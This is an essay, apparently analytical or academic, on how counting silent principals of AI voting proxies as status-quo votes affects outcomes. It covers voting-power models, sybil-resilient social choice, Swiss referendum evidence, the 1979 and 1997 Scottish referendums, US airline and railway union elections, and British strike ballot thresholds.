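In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose analysed the coin-flip case to find out how far a small group could control a much larger one by always voting together. Wellcome Collection's archive record *Graph and Tabulated Data* (1946) lists a table, "Percentages of Decisions Controlled by Resolute Blocs", that he drew up for an essay on the subject. A status-quo default creates such a bloc, although its members never agreed to vote together and may not know they belong to it.

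Lindner and Machover (2003) set out Penrose's assumptions in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*: everyone votes yes or no, a simple majority decides, and the voters outside the bloc choose independently, with equal chances of yes and no. If there are $n$ such voters, the lead of one side over the other has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. A bloc of $\sqrt{n}$ votes wins about 84% of the time, and a bloc of $2\sqrt{n}$ about 98% of the time. The larger bloc equals 2% of the independent voters when there are 10,000 of them (200 people), but 0.2% when there are a million (2,000 people). So in this model, the share of defaults needed to block nearly all change shrinks as the electorate grows.

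The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about voters' reasons. If each person's choice is independent, large votes almost always end close to 50–50, and a small bloc can decide them. But real voters react to the same news, campaigns and economic conditions, which move many people in the same direction. Adding more voters doesn't cancel out these shared effects.

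Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-flip model against election results in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. The model predicts that the winning margin, as a percentage of the vote, shrinks in proportion to $n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of voters. In state results for US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16, so margins shrank with state size much more slowly than predicted. The exponent was also closer to 0 than to −0.5 in elections to US state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and in European national elections.

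Gelman and colleagues ran a simulation to check whether shared swings explained the difference. They shifted each year's presidential results so that the national vote was even, and shuffled the 435 congressional districts at random between states. This removed the national, regional and state swings, and the exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the value expected if votes were coin flips.

These were mostly contests between parties or candidates, and votes on policy may behave differently. Still, the result is a good reason to prefer a model in which support itself varies. Shared influences may be even stronger when people vote through AI. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, point out that if several voters delegate to the same AI model, a single bias can affect all their votes.

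The standard deviation of 10 points is only an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. With a standard deviation of 5 points, which Gelman and colleagues use as an illustration, the chance of change falls to 13% at a default share of 10% and to 0.6% at 20%. Average support also matters, since people may be more likely to put a proposal to a vote if they expect it to be popular. If support averages 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a default share of 20% cuts the chance of passing from 84% to 40%.

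Support may also not follow a bell curve. *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems* (Grimmett, 2018) describes a polarised case in which each voter's chance of saying yes is either one third or two thirds, with equal probability, and is the same for everyone in a given vote. In a large electorate, support is then always close to 33% or 67%. A default share of 20% would have almost no effect, because proposals with 67% support would still pass. A default share of 30% would raise the required support to 71% and block almost every proposal. In a group with opinions like these, the default share could rise for years without affecting results, and then suddenly block almost all change.

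### A choice between three options

With more than two options, a default can keep the existing policy in place even when expressed support for change is well above what a yes-or-no vote would require. Suppose 100 proxies vote on two possible replacements for an existing policy, and the option with the most votes wins. Thirty-five principals want A, 30 want B, 15 want to keep the existing policy, and 20 have said nothing. The 20 default votes raise the existing policy's total from 15 to 35, level with A. If ties go to the existing policy, it stays, although 65 of the 80 principals who stated a preference, or 81%, wanted to replace it. In a yes-or-no vote with the same share of defaults, just over 62.5% would have been enough.

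The supporters of change lose because they are split. If they all backed A, it would win by 65 to 35. Opponents could exploit the split by proposing a third replacement that takes a few votes from A.

In a yes-or-no vote, a fixed share of defaults has the same effect as a supermajority rule, but Meir and colleagues show that this isn't true with three or more options. If five people move from B to A, A beats the existing policy by 40 to 35, with exactly half of the expressed votes. A rule requiring more than 62.5% of those votes would keep the existing policy. It would do so even if 40 people voted for A, 40 voted for B and nobody voted for the existing policy. Under the default, the existing policy would then finish last, with 20 votes.

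The group could avoid the split by voting first on whether to replace the policy and then on the replacement. Change would win the first vote by 65 to 35. But the existing policy isn't an option in the second vote, so a status-quo default gives the 20 silent proxies no instruction. The first vote is also risky for voters, since someone who prefers A to the existing policy may like B least.

Comparing the options in pairs deals with that risk. Meir and colleagues discuss a rule that adopts an option only if it beats every other option one-on-one, and otherwise keeps the existing policy. To beat the existing policy in the original example, A needs 51 votes, so at least 16 of B's 30 supporters must join A's 35. This restores the 62.5% requirement for that comparison, because A must get more than 50 of the 80 expressed votes. A would also have to beat B, and the default again gives the silent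 proxies no way to choose between them.

### Choosing an amount

When a group votes on an amount, a default can alter the result without blocking change completely. Suppose a group sets its budget at the median of everyone's preferred amounts. The existing budget is 100, and the amounts people asked for are spread evenly from 100 to 200. Under abstention, the new budget is 150.

Now suppose 20% of the votes are defaults, all at 100. They are the lowest votes, so reaching the midpoint takes another 30% of the count. Expressed votes make up 80% of the count, and 30 divided by 80 is 37.5%, so the median is 37.5% of the way from 100 to 200. The budget is 137.5 instead of 150. When nobody has asked for less than the existing amount, the position of the median among expressed votes is:

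$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}-u}{1-u}$$

At a default share of 10%, the budget would be 144.4, and at 40% it would be 116.7. At 50% or more, it would stay at 100.

Meir and colleagues prove that adding votes for the status quo in this way has the same effect as removing an equal number of votes from the far end. With 80 expressed votes and 20 defaults, the group could ignore the defaults, discard the 20 votes for the largest budgets and take the median of the other 60, which would again be 137.5.

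The median also matches the requirement for yes-or-no votes. At 137.5, exactly 62.5% of the people who spoke want a larger budget, which is the level that support must exceed at this default share. A higher budget would have less support.

If nobody changes their mind, the budget stays at 137.5 after the first vote instead of rising to 150 over several years. In the second year, the defaults move to 137.5, the new existing budget. That puts 30% of all votes below the existing budget, 20% at it and 50% above it, so the vote leaves it unchanged. A group with the same opinions that started with a budget of 200 would cut it to 162.5 and then keep it there.

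A temporary fall in the default share can change the budget permanently. If the share drops to 15% in the third year, the budget rises from 137.5 to 141.2. When the share returns to 20% a year later, the budget stays at 141.2, because the defaults have also moved to that figure.

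## Judging what silence can be taken to mean

A status-quo default would do little harm if nearly everyone who said nothing was content with the existing policy. How often it gives the wrong result depends on $r$, the fraction of unspecified principals who would favour change if someone asked them. (In the earlier formula for inferred votes, $r$ stood for what the proxies predict. Here it stands for what the principals would actually answer.)

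Suppose for simplicity that everyone entitled to vote has a proxy. Support for change in the whole group, silent people included, is then:

$$\text{full support} = p(1-u) + ru$$

Change has a full majority if this sum exceeds one half. The default leaves out the second term, which amounts to assuming that $r$ is 0, meaning that no silent principal would want the change.

Abstention also involves an assumption about $r$, but a much looser one. If silent principals think like the people who spoke, $r$ equals $p$, and full support is $p$. If they are evenly split, $r$ is one half, and the condition $p(1-u) + \tfrac{u}{2} > \tfrac{1}{2}$ also reduces to $p > \tfrac{1}{2}$. Abstention gives the same result as a full count in both cases. So a defender of abstention only has to show that silent principals don't lean too heavily against the majority of those who spoke.

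### The break-even point

Suppose 60 of 100 principals have expressed a view and 70% of them favour a change. That makes 42 supporters, 18 opponents and 40 silent principals. The change passes by 42 to 18 under abstention and fails by 42 to 58 under the default. A majority of all 100 principals is 51, so the change has majority support if at least 9 of the silent 40 would support it. The default therefore matches the full majority only if at most 8 of the 40 would, which means $r$ is at most 20%.

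In general, the default is right to block a change if $r$ is no higher than:

$$r^* = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - p(1-u)}{u}$$

| Expressed support | 20% silent | 40% silent | 60% silent | 80% silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 30% | 42.5% | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| 60% | 10% | 35% | 43.3% | 47.5% |
| 70% | passes | 20% | 36.7% | 45% |
| 80% | passes | 5% | 30% | 42.5% |

In the cells marked "passes", change wins even under the default because its declared supporters make up more than half of the group. A change that most people oppose can never pass under the default, so the only possible error is keeping a policy that most people want to replace.

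The break-even point is always below 50% when most of the people who spoke want change. The default is therefore right only if the silent principals lean against change, but the lean can be very slight when most people are silent. With 80% silent and 55% expressed support, the default is right if 48.8% or fewer of the silent principals favour the change. When participation is low, the right answer depends almost entirely on what the silent principals want, whichever rule the group uses, so low participation isn't evidence against the default.

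If $r$ is below the break-even point, abstention passes a change that most people oppose. It can also keep a policy that most people want to replace, and in that case the default makes the same mistake. For example, if only 24 of the 60 people who spoke want a change, both rules reject it, even if 27 of the silent 40 also want it and supporters are therefore a majority of 51 out of 100.

### Silence without an opinion

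Some silent principals have a view they never told their proxy, and others have no view at all. *How representative are referendums?* (Leininger and Heyne, 2017) uses surveys taken after 148 Swiss national referendums. On average, 23.5% of respondents had no opinion on the proposal. Leininger and Heyne treat these people as indifferent and leave them out when calculating majorities.

If 20 of the 40 silent principals in the example have no view and are left out, the 42 declared supporters are a majority of the remaining 80, whatever the other 20 silent principals think. The default is then wrong for every value of $r$. The same is true whenever fewer than 24 of the 40 silent principals have a view.

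The cost of switching policies is a better reason to read silence as support for the existing one, but it doesn't show that silent people are any more opposed to change than the people who spoke. Shapiro and Talmon describe a voter who takes the value of the new state and subtracts both the value of the present state and the cost of switching. Someone who rates the new policy at 6, the current one at 5 and the cost of switching at 2 gets −1, so they would vote no despite preferring the new policy. People who express a view can also take this cost into account, so $p$ should already reflect it.

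People also stay silent because they trust others to decide. Hessami and Resnjanskij (2018), in *Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias*, explain this with the swing voter's curse. An uninformed person's vote matters only if it changes the result. If better-informed people with the same goals would otherwise have chosen well, changing the result makes it worse. So abstaining can be sensible even when voting is free and the person has a slight preference. A principal who is silent for this reason wants the proxy to abstain too. Under a status-quo default, the proxy would instead vote for the status quo, which might cancel the vote of someone the principal trusted.

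A person who is silent on one question usually hasn't withdrawn from voting altogether. According to Swissinfo's *Why voter turnout is so low in Switzerland*, electoral registers in the canton of Geneva show that only around 10% of eligible voters never cast a ballot. Leininger and Heyne cite research in which about two thirds of Swiss citizens choose which referendums to vote in. Principals may likewise speak up on some questions and not on others.

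If principals knew about the default, received notice of each vote and could answer in a few seconds, a supporter of change who still said nothing would have little ground for complaint. But announcing the rule would encourage opponents of a change to stay silent. Suppose the 18 opponents in the example do so, and half of the original 40 silent principals favour the change. The silent group grows to 58, of whom 20 favour the change, so $r$ falls from 50% to 34%. Silence is then better evidence of opposition, but the change still fails by 42 to 58 even though 62 of the 100 principals want it.

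### Adding votes for the status quo

Research on fake accounts provides a mathematical argument for counting silence against change. Meir and colleagues add their virtual votes for the status quo because some accounts in an online vote may be fake ("sybils") and many real members don't vote. They extend a model from *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019), which assumed that every real person votes.

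Meir and colleagues judge a voting rule by two properties, safety and liveness. Safety means that the rule doesn't impose a change the real members don't want. If $s$ is the status quo, a rule $R$ is $\alpha$-safe if:

$$R(V^+) \in B\big(s;\, \overline{G}_\alpha(H)\big)$$

Here $V^+$ is the set of people and fake accounts that voted, and $H$ is the set of all real people, silent or not. $\overline{G}_\alpha(H)$ contains every result that a majority vote of $H$ could give if up to a fraction $\alpha$ of them voted differently. $B$ contains those results, the status quo and, when people vote on an amount, anything in between. A yes-or-no vote has nothing in between, so a 0-safe rule always gives either the status quo or the choice of the full majority.

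Liveness means that the real people who do vote can bring about change. A rule is $\beta$-live if, for every option $a$ other than the status quo:

$$a \in \overline{R}_\beta(V^+)$$

The set $\overline{R}_\beta(V^+)$ contains every result the rule could give if up to a fraction $\beta$ of the real people who voted had voted differently. Under a 1-live rule, change passes if all the real people who voted support it, even if every fake account votes against it.

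Let $\mu$ be the silent fraction of all members, $\sigma$ the fake fraction, and $\tau$ the number of virtual votes divided by the number of votes cast. Meir and colleagues' Corollary 5 says that the rule is 0-safe exactly when:

$$\tau \geq \frac{1+\sigma}{1-\mu} - 1$$

With no fake accounts, this becomes $\tau \geq \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$. The number of votes cast is a fraction $1-\mu$ of the membership, so the number of virtual votes must be at least a fraction $\mu$ of it, or one for each silent member, which is what a status-quo default adds.

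In the example, fewer than 40 virtual votes wouldn't be enough. Suppose 50 of the 60 people who spoke support a change, 10 oppose it, and the rule adds only 39 votes for the status quo. The change passes by 50 to 49. But if all 40 silent people oppose it, the group is split 50–50, with no majority for change. A fortieth virtual vote produces a tie, which keeps the status quo.

Corollary 5 also sets an upper limit on the share of members who are silent. With no fake accounts, the rule is 1-live only if $\tau$ is below 1, so there must be fewer virtual votes than votes cast. The rule can therefore be both 0-safe and 1-live only if less than half of the group is silent. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better. If half or more of the members are silent, they might all oppose a change that everyone else supports, so a 0-safe rule has to reject it. Fake accounts lower the limit,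 because the rule needs an extra virtual vote for each of them. The general condition is $3\sigma + 2\mu < 1$, so if 10% of accounts are fake, the silent share must be below 35%.

All of this assumes the worst case, in which every silent person opposes the change. Meir and colleagues also consider a case they say "might be more realistic", in which chance determines who votes. Silent people then have the same mix of opinions as everyone else, so $r$ equals $p$. By Corollary 8, the rule is then 0-safe in a large group when $\tau \geq \frac{\sigma}{1-\mu}$. With no fake accounts, this threshold is zero, so the group needs no virtual votes and abstention is enough.

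In a smaller group, the people who vote might be unrepresentative by chance, but that risk falls quickly as more people vote. Suppose 45% of a large membership supports a change and 1,000 randomly chosen members vote on it. By the inequality that Meir and colleagues use, the change has less than a 0.7% chance of winning at least half of those votes.

So the same model supports the status-quo default if silent people might all be opponents, and abstention if they are a random sample. A later paper, *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice* (Meir, 2025), gives a reason to doubt that they are random. Supporters of the more popular option may be less informed or find it harder to vote, so the less popular option can win.

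Meir and colleagues' results on delegation suggest a way to avoid deciding what silence means. If each silent person's vote goes to someone who agrees with them, a yes-or-no vote has the same result as if everyone had voted. An AI proxy with accurate information about its principal's view would have the same effect, but a proxy needs a default only when it lacks that information.

### Wrongly keeping a policy

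The worst-case argument depends heavily on how Meir and colleagues define safety. Under their definition, a rule is unsafe if it passes a change that most people oppose, but not if it keeps a policy that most people want to replace. They note that returning the status quo "is always safe", so a rule that rejected every proposal would count as safe even if everyone wanted change.

Liveness rules out that extreme case but little else, because it requires only that a change can pass when all the real people who vote support it. In the example of 42 supporters, 18 opponents and 40 silent principals, the default is both 0-safe and 1-live. Yet it would keep the existing policy even if all 40 silent principals wanted the change, bringing its support to 82 out of 100.

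The conclusion reverses if "safe" is defined the opposite way, as never keeping a policy that the full majority wants to replace. The worst case is then that every silent person wants change, so a safe rule would have to add one vote for change per silent person. Silence itself gives no reason to prefer either definition. The original definition makes more sense when there are fake accounts, because someone who creates them probably wants to push something through, such as a payment to themselves. That reason doesn't apply to a proxy system without fake accounts.

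Treating the two mistakes equally gives a different answer, even with worst-case reasoning. If the example group passes the change, the worst possibility is that all 40 silent principals oppose it, in which case the group has overruled a majority of 58 to 42, a margin of 16. If it keeps the policy, the worst possibility is that all 40 support the change, in which case it has overruled a majority of 82 to 18, a margin of 64. Passing the change therefore has the smaller worst case. For any numbers, the smaller worst case comes from following the majority of those who spoke, as abstention does.

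A group may have good reasons to treat an unwanted change as the worse mistake, such as when it is deciding whether to sell a park it could never buy back. In the earlier example, keeping the policy is the better choice only if an unwanted change is at least 4 times as bad as an unwanted delay, because 64 is 4 times 16. The ratio is also 4 if every value of $r$ from 0 to 100% is equally likely, because there is then an 80% chance that most people support the change and a 20% chance that most oppose it.

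More generally, if an unwanted change is $w$ times as bad, the same worst-case comparison says to count this fraction of the silent principals as no votes:

$$\frac{w-1}{w+1}$$

At $w = 3$, the group should count half of the silent members against change, and at $w = 19$, it should count 90% of them. It should count all of them, as the status-quo default does, only if one unwanted change would be worse than any number of wrongly blocked changes. That seems hard to defend for ordinary policies that a later vote could reverse.

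Virtual votes for the status quo can also make low turnout more harmful. Suppose 60 of 100 people want a change, as in an example from Meir, but 25 of the 60 say nothing while all 40 opponents speak. The change loses 35 to 40 if the silent people are counted as abstaining. Under the default it loses 35 to 65, and it would still fail on a 50-50 tie if another 15 supporters spoke up.

### When a canton fined people for not voting

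The best evidence on what silent people would do comes from places that made them vote. From 1925, the Swiss canton of Vaud fined people for not voting in federal referendums. The fine was 2 francs, slightly more than a low-skilled worker earned in an hour, and the police went to people's homes to collect it. The canton suspended the rule from 1940 to 1945 and abolished it in 1948.

*Does Compulsory Voting Increase Support for Leftist Policy?* (Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, 2016) compares districts in Vaud with districts in cantons where voting was voluntary throughout. It uses 21 federal referendums between 1908 and 1948 in which the two main parties, the left-wing Social Democrats and the right-wing Free Democrats, gave opposite advice. Everyone voted on the same proposals, so a change in Vaud that didn't occur elsewhere was probably due to the fines. Before 1925, turnout and party support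 had followed similar trends in both groups of districts. The Social Democrats had also opposed the fines, so the law wasn't an attempt by the left to help itself.

The fines raised turnout by 33 percentage points, to 83%. As a share of everyone eligible, votes for the Social Democrats' position rose by 23 points and votes for the Free Democrats' position rose by 10, although the 10-point increase was not statistically significant. If the people who already voted didn't change their minds, about 70% of the new voters sided with the left. Under voluntary voting, roughly 24% of voters would have done so (about 12% of those eligible, on a turnout of 50%).

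That is far from random participation, but it doesn't fit the status-quo default either, because the new voters leaned left whether the left wanted change or opposed it. Bechtel and colleagues estimate that compulsory voting raised support in Vaud by 22 points for a 1935 initiative that included a minimum wage and higher unemployment benefits, and by 30 points for a 1947 initiative on the right to work. It cut support by 15 points for a 1933 bill to reduce public officials' pay, which the Social Democrats opposed.

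The lean also varied by issue. On issues central to the left, such as pensions and labour rights, the fines raised turnout by 26 points and support for the left's position by 15. On other issues, turnout and support both rose by 41 points, so nearly all of the new votes went to the left. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that parties had already mobilised their supporters on the central issues. A value of $r$ measured on one question may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

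Even so, the left's average share of valid votes rose only from about 23% to 42%, so including people who would otherwise have stayed silent usually wouldn't have changed which side had a majority in Vaud. The estimated 19-point increase also falls to 12 points without adjustments for local trends and characteristics. Across all Swiss cantons from 1908 to 1970, where enforcement was often weaker, compulsory voting went with a 10-point rise in turnout and a 4-point rise in the left's share.

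The direction of these results may not hold for other votes. Only men could vote in Swiss federal referendums at the time, and a fixed fine puts most pressure on people with low incomes. The political lean of non-voters can also change. Swissinfo reports that the Swiss "silent majority" later became more likely to favour right-wing and nationalist parties.

### What non-voters say they want

Surveys cover more votes than the Vaud study and show smaller differences. Leininger and Heyne used surveys from 1981 to 1999 that also asked non-voters how they would have voted. Turnout in the 148 referendums averaged 40.8%. The majority of non-voters disagreed with the official result in 22 referendums (15%), and the majority of the whole population, voters and non-voters together, disagreed in about 11 (7.4%).

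Swiss referendums leave non-voters out of the count, just as abstaining proxies would leave out silent principals. About 93% of the time, this rule gave the same result as a majority of the whole electorate would have. A status-quo default would have done much worse on proposals that passed, because with 59% of the electorate silent and counted against change, no proposal could have passed, however popular it was.

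Leininger and Heyne describe two earlier studies with similar results. Di Giacomo (1993) found that full participation would have changed the outcome of 6 of 60 referendums in the 1980s. Lutz (2007) estimated that full participation would have changed the yes share by 5 to 10 points in half of 144 referendums, and by less in the rest. At average turnout, a shift of that size means non-voters' support differed from voters' by roughly 8 to 17 points. If 55% of voters favoured a proposal, non-voters' support would have been between about 38% and 72%, well above the 0% that the default assumes.

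The surveys probably make voters and non-voters look more alike than they were. Some people claim to have backed the winning side, and some non-voters say they voted. Leininger and Heyne reweighted the answers to match real turnout but couldn't fully correct for either problem. In 54 of the 148 referendums, the estimate was also too close to 50% to be sure which side most of the population supported.

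A deeper problem is that people who ignored a question may have no settled view on it. Leininger and Heyne quote the political scientist Arend Lijphart, who warned that non-voters in surveys have often given the question little thought and might vote quite differently if a campaign mobilised them. Georg Lutz told Swissinfo that non-voters lack interest in politics and "don't have a clear preference". If so, many non-voters form their survey answers on the spot. A principal who has not thought about the subject would do the same when answering a proxy's question, so $r$ may depend partly on how the proxy asks it.

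### Whether unsure people vote no

The default would be easier to defend if people who are unsure about a proposal nearly always rejected it. Hessami and Resnjanskij tested this with survey data from 223 Swiss federal referendums between 1981 and 2010. They measured how complex each proposal was by counting the words about it in the government's official booklet. They estimated the decision to vote and the choice between yes and no together in one statistical model, because people who vote on a complex proposal may differ from those who stay away.

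Complexity made people more likely to vote no. Moving from a simple proposal (at the 10th percentile of complexity) to a complex one (at the 90th) cut approval by 5.6 percentage points, enough to defeat an additional 12% of the proposals. People who said it was rather difficult to form an opinion were 11.5 points less likely to vote and 4.7 points more likely to reject the proposal.

Hessami and Resnjanskij also found that people with a bias towards the status quo were more likely to abstain. This suggests that $r$ is somewhat lower than $p$, but the effect is far too small to justify the default in most cases. In the example with 70% expressed support, suppose that all 40 silent principals were unsure and that this lowered their support by 4.7 points. Then $r$ would be about 65%, while the default is justified only if $r$ is 20% or less. Even an effect three times as large would leave $r$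 at about 56%.

Evidence from the United States is more mixed. In *Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments*, Robinson and Warshaw (2023) asked about four subjects, including Medicaid expansion and background checks on guns. They compared a standard survey question with one that drew attention to the status quo and one in the language of a ballot initiative. They concluded that status quo bias probably explains part, but not all, of the gap between opinion polls and ballot results, and that the effect didn't always go in the predicted direction.

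Some of the apparent preference for the status quo may be a response to negative arguments. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2021 study by the political scientists Joshua Dyck and Shanna Pearson-Merkowitz, who found that it is easier to persuade people to vote no on an initiative than to vote yes. They conclude that negative arguments are more powerful, and reject the idea that uninformed voters are inclined to vote no by default. *All or Nothing*, a survey experiment using three real measures from the 2022 US midterm elections, also found a negativity bias, strongest on the most complex and least polarised measure. If Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz are right, a principal who hasn't heard the campaign against a proposal has no particular tendency to oppose it, and a proxy that votes no for them may be expressing opposition they never had.

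## What happened where non-voters counted against change

No AI proxy system has a declared status-quo default, but people have voted under rules with a similar effect. The clearest cases are a Scottish referendum, union elections at American airlines and railways, and strike ballots in Britain. A newer scheme at ExxonMobil is closer to AI proxies in one respect, because the company casts votes for shareholders who have said nothing about the proposals.

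### Two referendums in Scotland

On 1 March 1979, Scots voted on whether to set up an elected assembly with powers transferred from the UK Parliament. The assembly won 51.6% of the vote, with 1,230,937 votes for and 1,153,502 against. But George Cunningham, a Labour member of Parliament, had added a requirement to the law that at least 40% of the registered electorate vote yes. Only 32.9% of the 3,747,112 registered voters did, so the assembly was never set up.

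A rule like Cunningham's is an approval quorum, which requires a minimum share of everyone entitled to vote to support change. Cunningham's required 1,498,845 yes votes, or 62.9% of the valid votes at that turnout. Change therefore needed more than three supporters for every two opponents, although the vote looked like a simple majority contest.

A status-quo default covering the whole electorate would have been harsher still. Yes would have needed more than half of the electorate, or 78.6% of the valid votes. The 40% rule fell between the two, and it's possible to say exactly where. If $t$ is turnout and $a$ is the approval quorum, the quorum has the same effect as counting this fraction of the non-voters as no votes:

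$$\frac{2a-t}{1-t}$$

In 1979, requiring support from 40% of the electorate had the same effect as counting 45% of non-voters against change. That share would have been 60% at a turnout of 50%, and zero at a turnout of 80%, where 40% of the electorate is half of the voters. Requiring support from 50% of the electorate counts all non-voters against change at any turnout, as the status-quo default does when everyone has a proxy.

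The yes vote fell short of 40% of the electorate in every area, and turnout strongly affected how far short it fell. In the Western Isles, 55.8% of voters said yes, the highest share in Scotland, but only half of the electorate voted, so the yes vote was 27.8% of the electorate. In Lothian, voters split almost evenly, but turnout was higher, so the yes vote was 33.0%.

Errors in the register also counted against the assembly. Officials subtracted 40,200 names from the total to allow for people who had died, were in prison or had registered at two addresses, which raised the yes share from 32.5% to 32.9%. The Scottish National Party surveyed the register in one Edinburgh constituency and argued that it was still so out of date that 40% was almost unattainable there. Abandoned accounts could cause a similar problem in a proxy system, since a proxy with a status-quo default would keep voting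 no for a principal who had died or left the group.

The 40% rule may or may not have blocked something most Scots wanted. By the break-even calculation in the previous section, a majority of the electorate favoured the assembly if at least 47.2% of the non-voters did. Polls in the last week had yes either level or three points ahead, so opinion was probably close to evenly split. The rule didn't settle the argument, and the disappointed side campaigned under the slogan "Scotland said 'yes'". The Scottish National Party withdrew its support from the minority Labour government, which lost a confidence vote by one vote on 28 March. The Conservatives won the election that followed, and Parliament repealed the law in June.

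Scots voted again in September 1997 on whether to have a parliament and whether it should be able to vary taxes. This time a simple majority was enough, and both proposals passed easily. The table shows all three results under the 1979 rule and under a full status-quo default.

| Question | Yes, as share of votes | Yes, as share of electorate | Share of votes needed under the 40% rule | Share of votes needed if all non-voters count as no |
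|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, 1979 | 51.6% | 32.9% | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Parliament, 1997 | 74.3% | 44.7% | 66.5% | 83.2% |
| Tax powers, 1997 | 63.5% | 38.1% | 66.7% | 83.4% |

Under the 40% rule, Scotland would have got its parliament but not the power to vary taxes, which would have fallen 76,581 votes short. Adjusting the register probably wouldn't have saved the tax powers, since officials would have had to remove about 191,000 names, nearly five times as many as in 1979. Under a full default, both proposals would have failed, even though almost three quarters of voters wanted the parliament.

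These are recalculations of votes that people cast under a different rule. Polls in 1997 gave the parliament a lead of at least 35 points, so its supporters had little reason to try to raise turnout. With a quorum, they would surely have tried harder.

### Union elections at airlines and railways

The National Mediation Board, a US federal agency, runs the elections in which airline and railway workers decide whether to unionize. For 75 years, a union needed votes from a majority of all eligible workers. The standard ballot had no way to vote against the union, so workers who opposed it didn't vote. In 2010 the Board changed the requirement to a majority of votes cast and added a "no" option. The Board's *Representation Election Procedure* (2010) sets out its reasons and the objections at length, and is probably the most thorough official argument about how to count non-voters.

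The old rule had little reasoning behind it. In its first annual report, in 1935, the Board explained only that it had chosen what seemed best "from an administration point of view". Almost all railway workers already belonged to a union then, and most elections were contests between unions, so the Board probably gave little thought to workers who wanted none. It may also have wanted to prove to hostile employers that a new union had real support. Where both sides agreed to accept a majority of votes cast, the Board used that instead. By 2010 most elections involved a single union, so the rule was mostly used to decide whether workers would have a union at all, rather than which one.

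The Board changed the rule mainly to make election results more accurate. People fail to vote because of travel, illness, indifference or religious belief, and the voter lists included some laid-off workers who were out of touch with their colleagues. A group of political scientists, including Elinor Ostrom and Robert Putnam, told the Board there was "absolutely no reason to presume non-voters wish to cast a negative vote". The Teamsters union provided the best evidence. The Board sometimes reran an election with a yes-or-no ballot after an employer had interfered, and in those reruns 12% of workers didn't vote, even though opponents could vote no.

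That figure allows a rough estimate of how much the old rule raised the requirement. Suppose that in a workforce of 1,000, 480 want a union, 400 don't, and 120 would not vote under any rule. The union loses under the old rule because it needs 501 votes, but wins under the new one by 480 to 400. The old rule therefore required support from 501 of the 880 workers willing to vote, or 57%. The estimate is rough because workers in a rerun had just been through a dispute with their employer and may have been unusually eager or unusually afraid to vote.

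Under the old rule, opponents could vote against a union only by not casting a ballot, so it would be a mistake to put every non-voter into the formula as a silent principal. Nearly all the ballots cast were for a union, which put expressed support close to 100% whatever the workers thought. Nobody could tell from the count which non-voters were the 400 opponents and which were the 120 who didn't want to take part.

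Elizabeth Dougherty, the Board's chairman, dissented. She thought the old rule was the most accurate way to find out whether a majority positively wanted a change. Voting instructions were clear, workers had at least three weeks to vote by telephone or computer from anywhere in the world, and unions and often employers spent heavily to explain what not voting meant. She argued that a worker who stayed silent under those conditions had made a choice, and that this silence was easier to interpret than silence would be under the new rule.

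This is a serious argument, and it has some force for AI proxies too, if principals know about the default and hear about each vote. But it applies much better to opponents than to people who are indifferent. Dougherty argued that counting indifferent people against a change was appropriate because they didn't positively want it either. That is a view about how much support a change ought to have, and it doesn't make the count a more accurate measure of opinion.

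She also argued, not quite correctly, that people prevented from voting lose out equally under both rules. If illness keeps a supporter from voting, the union loses one vote under either rule, but the old rule also counts that supporter as an opponent.

Employers and railway groups also warned that unions with less support would lead to more strikes and more raids by rival unions. The Board replied that nobody had produced evidence for this, and that it had already used other ballots without trouble. Critics also complained that the Board had made it easier to bring in a union, by no longer counting silent workers against it, but no easier to remove one. Challengers who wanted an election to replace an existing union still needed signed cards from more than half of the workers, so workers who did not sign helped to keep that union in place. Southwest Airlines called the requirement anomalous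 because it could exceed the number of votes needed to win. The Board kept it to prevent disruption, and Dougherty accused her colleagues of using stability as a reason only when it helped unions.

The Board also had a ballot with the opposite default. To remedy the worst cases of employer interference, it could certify the union unless a majority of eligible workers voted against it, so non-voters counted as supporters. The Board rarely used this ballot, but it shows that an agency can set a default to favor either side.

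The courts never decided which rule measured opinion better. The law gives the right to choose a representative to "the majority of any craft or class of employees", which could mean a majority of all workers or of those who vote. In a 1937 railway case, the Supreme Court had said that people who don't take part are presumed to accept the decision of those who do. The airlines' trade association sued over the new rule, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on 16 December 2011, with one of the three judges dissenting. According to Lubbers (2011), in *Rulemaking*, the court found the law ambiguous, the Board's reading permissible and the change of policy not arbitrary. Non-voters, previously counted as opposing the union, were now treated as "acquiescing to the outcome of the election", in the words of Justia's *Air Transport Assoc. of America v. Nat’l Mediation Bd* (2011).

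Unions had often won under the old rule. Delta Air Lines, which opposed the change, pointed out that unions had won 68% of the Board's elections since 1935 and 73% in 2009, compared with 58% in other industries, where a majority of votes cast was enough. A union supporting the change replied that 94% of elections in 1935 had produced a certified union. That figure isn't a fair comparison, because most of the 1935 elections were between rival unions, one of which was likely to win.

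Win rates can't show how much the old rule mattered, because unions choose when to ask for an election. If they need more support to win, they may wait until they have it, and the rule would then reduce the number of elections rather than the share that unions win. The National Mediation Board said it could not predict the effect on union success.

At Delta, two unions withdrew their applications just before or on the day that the National Mediation Board published its proposal, and one of them said openly that it was waiting for the change. The new procedure applied to applications from 1 July 2010, according to the Board's *Materials re the New NMB Voting Procedures* (2010). Delta's flight attendants voted under it that autumn but narrowly rejected the union. A before-and-after comparison of win rates would mix the effect of the rule with the effect of unions' decisions about when to apply.

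### Strike ballots in Britain

The Trade Union Act 2016 applied a version of Cunningham's 40% rule to strikes in Britain. From March 2017, every strike ballot needed a turnout of at least 50%. In important public services, such as hospitals, schools, fire services and transport, at least 40% of all members entitled to vote also had to support the strike.

| Turnout | Yes votes needed under the 40% rule, as share of votes | Yes votes needed if all non-voters count as no |
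|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | impossible |
| 60% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 57.1% | 71.4% |
| 80% | 50% | 62.5% |

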